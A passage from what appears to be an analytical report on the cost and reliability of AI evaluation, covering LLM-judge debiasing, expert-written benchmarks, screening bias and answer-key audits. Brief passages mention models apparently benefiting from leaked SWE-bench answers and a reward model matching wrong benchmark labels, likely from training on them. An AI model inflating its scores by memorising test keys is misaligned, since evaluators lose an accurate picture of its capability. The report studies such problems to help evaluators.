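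*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting ρ². In its simulations, judges with a ρ² of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of labels by about 1.5, and judges with a ρ² of 0.6 by about 2.3. At 0.2, the effective number of labels rose by only 6% in the worst case, so the paper advises against using judges below that level. It also recommends at least 30 gold labels per model, on randomly chosen items that the evaluator has not used to tune the judge's instructions. Tuning on the same items makes the judge look more accurate than it is, and debiasing then removes too little of the error.

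The paper recommends debiasing no matter how high the agreement is. In its simulation, a judge had a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". Tests on the judge's raw verdicts still found differences between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### Ways around the limit

The factor of two does not apply when judging an answer is easier than producing one. The limit rises to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Tasks that a program can check are the extreme case. Dorner and colleagues add that abundant data for training a specialised judge could also raise the limit. The limit matters less for the cheaper, weaker models that many applications use, because a leading model makes far fewer errors judging them than they make themselves.

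Evaluators can also save gold labels by assigning more of them to the kinds of item on which the judge is less reliable. Kim calculates that this saves up to 12.9% of the gold labels when ρ² is 0.8 on one kind of item and 0.1 on the other, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. Dorner and colleagues looked for larger gains by treating MMLU's 57 subjects separately. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, it reduced the number of gold labels needed by a factor of less than 2 in every subject.

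Angelopoulos and colleagues report larger savings with a method that sends an answer to the expensive rater more often when the cheap one is unsure. The method needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in chatbot comparisons, with a typical error of 5 points. But both raters were AI models. The expensive one was a majority vote over ten Gemini evaluations, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's labels. Human experts are probably harder to predict. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing the uncertain answers for expensive rating did little better than choosing at random.

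Another option is to accept an estimate that may be slightly biased but varies less. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the gold labels to set a plausible range for the judge's error rates, then find the best-fitting score within that range. This lowered the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few gold labels.

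Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, report a much larger saving. They ranked five versions of an AI system on 4,961 prompts and got 99% of the pairwise orderings right at a fourteenth of the cost, with gold labels on 5% of the prompts. This is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' result, because putting five systems in order can take far less precision than measuring each one's score. If the gaps between the systems are wide, the 250 or so gold labels might have been enough to rank them fairly well without a judge.

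Most results on real data have been closer to the limit or below it. In the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, debiasing rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it.

### Comparing models and reusing a correction

A judge often saves fewer labels when the evaluator compares two versions of a model on the same items, because pairing has already removed much of the variation that the judge could have explained. The judge's gain is the factor by which it multiplies the effective number of labels. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows that moving from a single score to a comparison multiplies the part of the gain above 1 by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*_e), where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results and *r*_e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. For example, if *r* is 0.6 and the judge's errors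 are independent, a judge that doubles the effective labels for a single score multiplies them by only 1.4 for the comparison.

Li measured how much an AI judge reduces the number of labels needed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues where automatic tests supply the reference verdict. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by 5%, as much as labelling about nine more tasks would have.

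Evaluators could still save many labels if they could fit a correction once and reuse it on every new model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a method that would allow this in principle. The evaluator uses gold labels to estimate the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. If these are 90% and 30%, and the judge accepts 60% of a new model's answers, the model's corrected score is (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 50%.

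The method assumes that the judge accepts correct answers at the same rate for every model, and likewise for wrong answers. Suppose the judge still accepts 90% of a new model's correct answers, but accepts 40% of its wrong answers instead of 30% because they are more persuasive. If the model's true score is 40%, the judge will accept 0.9 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 60% of its answers, and the old correction will put its score at 50%. Dividing by *J*, here 0.6, magnifies the error from any such mismatch, and the effect is larger for a weaker judge because its *J* is smaller.

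*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case in which AI judges ranked two models in the wrong order. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two judges put Gemma about 12 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

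Debiasing each model with its own gold labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the true gap. Fiedler concludes that evaluators should distrust every estimate when the judge is this poor. On mathematics questions, where the judges were better and the models almost tied, the same method gave estimates within about 1.2 points of the true gap.

Li found the same problem between successive versions of coding agents. Across 20 pairs of versions, applying the old version's correction to the new one raised the comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted more failed fixes from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94. If this pattern holds more widely, a correction fitted to last year's model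 will tend to inflate the score of this year's model, and evaluators will need new gold labels for each release.

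## What expert-written questions cost

When answers are graded against a stored answer key, most of the expense is in writing the questions. Two well-known benchmarks of this kind are Humanity's Last Exam, which covers over a hundred subjects, and FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

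### Recruiting and writing

Nearly 1,000 people contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Phan and colleagues offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Dividing the prize pool by the 2,500 public questions gives $200 per question, but at least 1,950 of them won no money.

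The $200 is a minimum because it leaves out staff, reviewers, computing and the time contributors spent on rejected submissions. That time was probably the largest item. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers recruited by a data company at $125 an hour. At that rate, if each of the 70,000 attempts to stump the models took half an hour, the time spent on them was worth about $4.4 million, or $1,750 per public question. The half-hour is a guess, and some of the work went into a private set of questions. Still, an evaluator who can't offer co-authorship of a famous paper should expect to pay much more than $200.

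FrontierMath began with 300 problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check and a less than 1% chance of guessing it (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Most answers are therefore large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. These rules make extra work for the problem's author, who may have an interesting result that doesn't reduce to a single checkable answer.

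An online forum post puts the cost of FrontierMath at $400,000 to $2 million, based on Epoch AI's job advertisements. The advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, $2,000 a month for full-time contributors and $200,000 a year for a project lead. The estimate assumes about 1,000 problems. The same arithmetic with 300 problems gives $190,000 to $1.14 million, or about $630 to $3,800 per problem. The top of that range assumes that 60 mathematicians worked full-time for three months, which seems unlikely.

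Tier 4 came later and cost more per problem. The professors and postdocs who wrote it each spent weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a problem with a checkable answer, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* reports a reward of $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, could not solve. If all 50 original Tier 4 problems earned that reward, the total was $375,000.

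### Screening against current models

Developers of hard benchmarks test each draft question on current models and drop the ones the models solve. For Humanity's Last Exam, a short-answer question went forward only if every screening model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 of the 70,000 submission attempts (19%) passed this screening. The public set has one question for every 28 attempts, although some attempts were probably revisions of the same question.

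Scientific American reports that 30 prominent mathematicians met in Berkeley in May 2025 and spent two days trying to stump o4-mini. They produced only 10 questions that did so, according to BroBible's *Artificial Intelligence Beat 30 Of The World's Best Mathematicians*, which averages six days of a mathematician's time per question. With eight-hour days, the $7,500 reward per question works out to about $156 an hour, excluding travel and staff costs. Some participants may have arrived with half-finished ideas, which would make the true time per question longer.

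Let *w* be the cost of writing a draft, *a* the share of drafts that stump the models, and *r* the cost of checking each survivor. The cost per surviving question is then

*w*/*a* + *r*

Only the writing cost per surviving draft grows as *a* falls, because nobody needs to check a draft that the models have solved. Suppose a draft takes two hours to write and a surviving draft takes four hours to check, all at $125 an hour, so that *w* is $250 and *r* is $500. If the share of drafts that survive falls from 50% to 5%, the total cost per surviving draft rises from $1,000 to $5,500.

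The rise is steeper for questions with correct answer keys. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, so nearly every draft with a wrong key passes the screen. Suppose 2 of every 100 drafts have wrong keys and both pass. They make up 4% of the surviving drafts if 50 survive, and 40% if only 5 survive. The last column of the table assumes that checking finds every wrong key and that the evaluator discards those questions.

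| Drafts that stump the models | Cost per surviving question | Survivors with a wrong key | Cost per surviving question with a correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 | 4% | $1,040 |
| 20% | $1,750 | 10% | $1,940 |
| 10% | $3,000 | 20% | $3,750 |
| 5% | $5,500 | 40% | $9,170 |

At these prices, a benchmark of 2,500 correct questions would cost about $2.6 million if half the drafts survive and $23 million if one in twenty does. Real authors would adapt by writing harder questions. More of their drafts would then survive, but each would take longer to write and probably to check.

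Models can sometimes answer questions that passed the screen. OpenAI's o1 was one of the screening models for Humanity's Last Exam, yet it answered 8% of the finished exam correctly. Phan and colleagues attribute this to random variation between runs. They also warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Screening also biases comparisons between models, because it removes questions that the screening models got right but keeps questions that only other models could have solved. A model that wasn't used for screening may therefore outscore one that was without being better. A fair comparison of the two requires questions selected without using either model.

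### Independent solving

The most reliable way to check an answer key is to have another expert solve each question without seeing the answer. If a solution takes two hours on average, solving all 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam once would take 5,000 hours. At $125 an hour, that would cost $625,000, more than the exam's prizes.

Phan and colleagues settled for a quicker review. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field scored each question for difficulty and precision, but didn't have to verify the solution if that would take more than five minutes. Each of the 13,000 questions got one to three reviews in the first round, at an estimated three to five minutes per review. That makes 650 to 3,250 hours, or about $81,000 to $406,000 at the same rate. The questions for the final set were chosen in a second round.

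Before release, the organisers also ran two audits in which reviewers from leading US universities examined samples of 300 questions. The question writers could answer any objection. One reviewer per question was often too few. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that settled whether an answer was right. Having two or three people solve every question would double or triple the $625,000.

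Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and a random sample got another review. Paying an expert to solve a problem in full independently can cost more than paying for the problem itself. Specialists typically need hours or days for a FrontierMath problem, and one eight-hour day at $125 an hour costs $1,000, the top fee in the job advertisements. Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two 40-hour weeks at that rate would cost $10,000, compared with the author's reward of $7,500.

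A reviewer who reads the author's solution needs far less time than one who solves the question from scratch, but may repeat the author's mistakes.

### Revision and secrecy

Work on a benchmark continues after its release. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers invited the public to report errors and checked each report by hand, with help from the question's author where needed. They also reviewed each question that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

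Epoch AI made a larger revision in June 2026, after models had flagged possible errors for mathematicians to examine. It corrected 135 of the 350 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12. Seven of the 12 were in Tier 4, and removing them raised the reward money per remaining problem in that tier from $7,500 to about $8,700. These figures don't include the mathematicians' time on the review.

Keeping the questions secret adds further burdens. Live Science reports that the Tier 4 authors had to sign nondisclosure agreements and discuss problems only through the messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned their emails and learned from them. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 remaining problems, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to many of the others.

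An evaluator who keeps questions private also gives up free labour. Thousands of outsiders can check a public question for mistakes, but a private one needs reviewers whom the evaluator trusts and probably pays. Few outsiders can run a private test, so its owner has to do that work. When three of the strongest models were available only through web apps, Epoch AI's staff gave them the 48 private Tier 4 problems and graded the answers by hand.

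Humanity's Last Exam has both a public and a private set of questions. Outsiders can check the public set, and if a model scored much higher on it than on the private set, that would suggest the model had seen the public answers in training. The organisers later reopened submissions, received thousands more questions, and built another private set from them.

### How long the questions stay useful

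FrontierMath's first three tiers stayed difficult for AI models for about 19 months. When they appeared in November 2024, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version in Epoch AI's own tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

Tier 4 lasted about 14 months. The best score was around 5% at its release in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and henry reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

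The end date for Humanity's Last Exam is less clear. Around its release in January 2025, the best score by a model that could read both its text and its images was 8%. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, listed the exam among "legacy evaluations" in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and used a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index. That suggests a useful life of about 21 months, though a benchmark can drop out of an index before it is fully saturated.

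| Benchmark | Questions at release | Money counted | Useful life | Cost per month | Cost per question per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | $500,000 in prizes | 21 months | $24,000 | $10 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 300 | $190,000 to $1.14 million, adjusted forum estimate | 19 months | $10,000 to $60,000 | $33 to $200 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 50 | up to $375,000 in rewards | 14 months | $27,000 | $540 |

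The monthly totals are similar, but one Tier 4 problem cost over 50 times as much per month of use as one question from Humanity's Last Exam. The totals for both are too low because they omit the cost of staff and reviewers, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, it is clear enough that the harder questions cost more and stopped being useful sooner.

There were also few of them. Measuring a score near 50% to within 5 points would take 384 problems, which at $7,500 each would cost $2.9 million, or about $206,000 for each of the 14 months. If each problem took an author three weeks, writing them all would take more than 20 person-years. A large AI company could afford this, but most academic groups could not, and finding enough capable authors might be harder than finding the money.

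Counting from release to saturation also overstates how long a very hard benchmark is useful, because the scores provide little information while every model is failing. GPT-5 Pro once held the Tier 4 record with 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference Epoch AI noted was not statistically significant. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and Fable 5 reached 88% around the middle of the year. If Tier 4 separated the leading models well for only six months, each problem cost $1,250 per useful month.

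Part of the late rise in FrontierMath scores came from corrections to the answer key. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, but those scores are from the uncorrected version, where a right answer could count as wrong. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected Tier 4. The models therefore improved less suddenly than the scores suggest.

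Buyers of questions can't rely on expert forecasts of how long the questions will remain too hard for models. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest of the original FrontierMath problems might remain so for several years. Epoch AI wrote that models might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades, but models had solved all of them after 14 months. Phan and colleagues were more cautious about their own exam and thought it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of 2025.

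A test's short life matters less if evaluators use it on many models. If they tested 30 models on Tier 4 before it saturated, the rewards came to $12,500 per model. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers' reviews of a single model's documents were worth about $48,500. The tasks are very different, but an answer key that cost $375,000 would cost less per model than those reviews once evaluators had used it on eight models.

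### How much of the work is underpaid

Experts may have written these benchmarks for less than the market price of their time. A Tier 4 author who spent two full-time weeks on a problem earned about $94 an hour from the $7,500 reward, and one who spent four weeks earned about $47. Both rates are below the $125 an hour for the data company's lawyers. If all 50 Tier 4 problems had taken four weeks at $125 an hour, writing them would have cost $1 million instead of $375,000.

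Humanity's Last Exam depended even more on goodwill. Its prizes averaged about $7 per attempt, and most accepted questions won no prize. Contributors had other reasons to take part, such as co-authorship, curiosity and the satisfaction of beating a machine.

Evaluators may find this goodwill harder to obtain as models improve. A contributor who stumps the models on one attempt in five may enjoy the contest, but one who fails nineteen times out of twenty is more likely to give up or ask for an hourly wage. If evaluators have to switch from prizes to wages, they will also pay for the failed attempts that prizes leave unpaid, so the price per question will rise faster than the amount of work each one takes.

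### Whether models can write the questions

AI agents can already build a rough test cheaply. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of nine agents three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and $100 for trial runs. Each agent had to build an automatically graded test of at least 100 questions on coding, professional work and reasoning. The researchers then ran the tests on 13 models and compared the results with 14 established benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval.

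The best test ordered about 75% of model pairs the same way as the established benchmarks. Guessing would get 50%, and no test could have got more than 91% because the established benchmarks disagree with one another. A much simpler method, drawing 120 existing public tasks at random within quotas set by people, got 68%. Eight agents produced tests that ran on all the models within budget, but only four of those tests ordered the models better than the random draw when compared on the same models. Each agent built just one test, so some of the differences between agents may be luck.

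The agents' tests were worse at reproducing actual scores. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the established benchmarks and 0 means none, the best test averaged 23, against 13 for the random draw. Some tests cut off the models' answers too early, and others let a few heavily weighted questions determine a whole subject's score. The agent whose test best matched the benchmark scores it could see did not do best on the hidden ones.

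A budget of $200 for 100 questions is $2 each, a hundredth of the prize money per question in Humanity's Last Exam. The comparison is unfair to human authors, because the agents could reuse public tasks that people had already answered. Even if the agents' questions rank models the same way existing benchmarks do, they may not be hard enough to replace those benchmarks.

A question that a model can solve is too easy to test that model, so a model writing hard questions for itself needs another source for the answers. It can sometimes start from the answer and build the question, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors, but a test made entirely of such questions would cover a narrow range of skills. In most subjects where this isn't possible, an expert still has to supply the answer.

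## Finding errors in the answer key

The experts who write benchmark questions sometimes get the answers wrong. These errors matter little when models fail most of the questions, but they can account for most of a strong model's apparent mistakes.

### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose a share *e* of the items have wrong keys, and a model answers a share *p* of all items correctly. If its wrong answers never happen to match a wrong key, its measured score is

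(1 − *e*)*p*

If a fraction *e* of the answer keys is wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − *e*, and gaps between models shrink in the same proportion. With 10% of the keys wrong, a true gap of 5 points becomes 4.5. On true-or-false items it becomes 4, because a wrong answer to a wrongly keyed item matches the key and receives credit.

With the same 10% of wrong keys, a model whose true accuracy is 98% scores about 88%. On 2,500 items, the sampling margin is ±1.3 points, while the wrong keys lower the score by 9.8 points. Buying 7,500 more items of the same quality would halve the margin but would not reduce the 9.8-point loss. In this example, the loss from wrong keys exceeds the sampling margin on any test with more than about 40 items, so the money would be better spent on checking the existing key.

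Wrong keys can also put models in the wrong order if some models match them more often than others. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's items have wrong keys. Model A answers 98% of the other items correctly and never matches a wrong key. Model B answers 96% of them correctly, but it was trained on the key and repeats it on 30% of the wrongly keyed items. A then scores 88.2% and B scores 89.4%. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a possible case among reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land suggests that it was either trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it.

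### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

Discarding draft questions that current models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5 of 100 drafts have wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the 95 sound drafts but never give the answer listed in a wrong key. The screen then leaves 19 sound questions and all 5 bad ones, so about 21% of the finished benchmark has wrong keys.

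Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes the general relation as

*θ* = *πc*/*f*

where *π* is the share of wrong keys before screening, *c* the share of wrongly keyed items that survive, *f* the share of all items that survive, and *θ* the share of wrong keys among the survivors. In the example, this is 0.05 × 1/0.24.

Guo tested the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Other researchers had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could count the wrong labels left after any screen. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main test got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were what a builder of hard tests would want, a correctly labelled picture of a single object. Each time a stricter screen halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor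 of about 1.4. The mechanism is the same for written questions, though the results may differ.

Careful review after the screen may remove many of the wrong labels. For ImageNet-A, a set of images that a classifier got wrong, people picked out the clear pictures after the screen. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself, although its screen also differed from the others in letting models choose among only 200 classes. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. Guo recommends that builders run their screen on a dataset whose errors are already known and publish the error rate among the items that remain.

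### Wrong answers in mathematics and science

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. About 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. The auditors combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

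The organisers responded with their own audits. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer per question, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer in the key counts as wrong.

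The exam could have ended up with this many errors even if contributors were careful. Only 19% of submission attempts passed the screen, so wrong keys in about 3% of all attempts could produce the 15.4% error rate, assuming reviewers caught none.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. These numbers overstate the errors in the key, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. On the revised exam, the seven models in the main comparison scored 8 to 12 points higher, and their order stayed the same.

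On the items where the question or answer changed, model scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Every model did better on these repaired items than on the full revised exam. Screening would produce this pattern, since a question with a wrong key gets through however easy it is. But the repair teams also used models to check solutions and suggest corrections, and if they favoured the models' answers, that would also make the repaired items look easy.

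The flawed items affected some models' scores more than others. Gemini 3 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 on these items by 11 points before the repair and by 1.5 points afterwards. Some models may have learned the published answers or been better at guessing what a badly worded question meant. In either case, the simple formula's assumption that models never get credit on a flawed item would be false.

FrontierMath had even more errors, despite expert review before release. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. Version 2, released on 12 June, corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's list of changes includes 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, so the rates in the two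 parts were similar.

Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to a summary of the announcement in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores may have been much closer to the highest achievable score than they appeared. If every error in Tiers 1–3 had caused the grading to reject right answers, a perfect model would have scored 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro, with its record of 50%, would have solved about 87% of the problems without errors. A perfect model would probably have scored higher than 57%, because some errors may not have affected the grading.

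### Right answers that the grading rejects

A benchmark can also fail a correct answer because its test or AI judge is faulty. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a model must repair open-source software and pass the tests that came with the original programmers' fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any issue they flagged.

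They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were so narrow that they rejected working repairs. For example, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a repair that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests required things that the description did not mention. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

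If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the maximum score would be about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. The Decoder reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, which would put the maximum near 41%, far below scores models had already reached. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since leaked answers can inflate its rivals' scores.

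OpenAI's own models had benefited from leaks as well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't, along with the software version that introduced it. An evaluator who finds a broken item may therefore want to exclude it from the score but keep running it, because a model that passes has probably seen the answer.

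The quality of the AI judge matters too, even on items with a written key. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician read every problem statement twice, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for marking against a single answer. Some of those asked for a proof, and 61 came from contest problems that included a picture, which was usually missing. GPT-5 correctly replied to 28 of the 61 that it did not have enough information, but GPT-5 mini, the judge, marked all 28 replies wrong.

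Ballon and colleagues then compared GPT-5 mini as a judge with Omni-Judge, a cheaper model trained for this benchmark. On the problems without tags, the two judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and attributed 14 to errors in the dataset. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it failed to determine whether two mathematical expressions were equal.

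Omni-Judge wrongly accepted about as many of GPT-5's answers as it wrongly rejected, so GPT-5's score differed by only 1 point between Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. The errors were less balanced for Gemini 3 Pro, which came first with 89.9% under GPT-5 mini but third with 83.4% under Omni-Judge.

Of the 14 dataset errors, 11 were wrong or incomplete keys. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 found that there are infinitely many pairs. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because its instructions were to trust the key. Omni-Judge marked it right, but only because it mistook the infinite family for the four pairs in the key.

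### Auditing a key when the models know more than its authors

A person who could never have found the infinite family can still check that (9, 2) works. So when models are stronger than the people who wrote the key, the auditor should ask the models for something a person can verify, such as a counterexample or the exact step where the author's solution goes wrong.

The best items to examine first are those where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. If the models all give different answers, the question may be hard. The models should come from several developers, because each finds errors that others miss. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models checked a set of biology data-analysis tasks in which experts had already found 24 problems. Together the models found 20 of them, but the best single model found 13.

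Agreement between models is a reason to check an item, but it doesn't prove the key wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks that flagged a question when at least half the models chose the same answer against the key. A second check of the roughly 1,000 flagged questions against authoritative sources found that the key was wrong in 24% and correct in 65%. Replacing the key with the models' shared answer on every flagged question would have introduced more errors than it removed.

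Better statistics can reduce false alarms. Land uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty from the full table of results. Items with unexpected patterns then stand out. In that audit, 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or had no objective answer, compared with 3% of unflagged ones.

At least two experts should then review each flagged item. They should see the key's answer and the models' answer in random order, without knowing which is which, so that they don't defer to the key's author or the models. When an item needed correction, Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams independently propose corrections and a third group choose between them.

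The auditor also needs a random sample of the undisputed items. Looking only at models' failures mostly turns up errors that lower scores. OpenAI's audit, for instance, covered tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it was unlikely to find tests lax enough to accept a bad repair. Disputed items may not contain most of the errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check labels in a test set of human choices between pairs of AI replies. Gemini judged 31.5% of the flagged labels wrong, but also 18.4% of labels picked at random.

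Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 items and the models' answers conflict with the key on 400. Experts check all 400, plus 150 of the other 2,100, which they solve without seeing the key. If 3 of the 150 have wrong keys, the best estimate is 42 wrong keys among those 2,100, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 120. If none of the 150 do, there could still be around 40. At two hours per item and $125 an hour, checking all 550 once costs about $138,000, compared with $625,000 for the whole benchmark.

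Some undisputed items will be too hard for the experts to solve. For these, the experts can ask a model for the best argument against the key's answer and then judge that argument, but this finds only errors that the model can detect.

A model that helps with the audit can also gain an unfair advantage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and models A and B would each give the right answer on 70 of those items, with 49 in common. If the audit covers only the corrections that A proposes, and experts approve all the valid ones, the keys for A's 70 items will be fixed. A gains credit for all 70, but B gains credit for only 49. B's other 21 right answers are still marked wrong, so two equally good models now differ by 2.1 percentage points, even though every correction was valid.

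Letting both models propose corrections removes the advantage in this example. An auditor can test for such an advantage by rescoring each model without the corrections that it alone proposed. A model's developers may also have audited the key used to test it, as Alibaba and its Qwen team did with HLE-Verified. That revision raised Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score by 8.2 points, less than the gains of four of the other six models, so there is no obvious sign that it favored Alibaba's own model.

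Leaving the final decision to a model is riskier. In the audit of human choices between AI replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone confirmed 191 label errors. At least two of three models from different developers agreed on only 118, and all three agreed on 38. The models differed mainly in their threshold for calling a label wrong, so if a single model decided, the size of the correction would depend heavily on which one the auditor picked.

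The auditor should set the rules for changing or dropping items before seeing how they affect scores, then publish both the original and revised keys and rescore older models against the revised one. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) proposes keeping some impossible questions, with "not available" as the correct answer. Under that rule, GPT-5 would have received credit for the 28 problems where it pointed out that information was missing.

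Other items will stay in doubt because experts disagree or nobody with the right knowledge is available. Zhai and colleagues labelled each of their 689 unresolved questions with the kind of specialist it needs. An evaluator can leave such questions out of the score in the meantime, but if they are harder than the rest, the remaining test will be easier than the original.

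## What it costs to have experts grade open-ended work

When a task has no answer key, experts have to grade each new model's work. Two projects have done this on a large scale. OpenAI's GDPval tests professional work, and in First Proof, a nonprofit benchmark, mathematicians referee proofs written by AI systems.

### Grading professional work

GDPval's public set has 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each comes with a deliverable, such as a report or a slide deck, that an experienced professional produced. A grader from the same occupation sees the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks the deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison takes just over an hour. At an assumed $100 an hour, grading one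 model costs about $200,000, and grading all seven models in the study costs about $1.4 million.

The true cost could be higher or lower. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, and at that pace the 1,980 comparisons would cost $360,000. The cost would be lower if each expert ranked several deliverables together, reading the request and the files only once. If that shared reading takes half of each hour, ranking three models' deliverables together takes two hours instead of three, and the cost per model falls to about $132,000.

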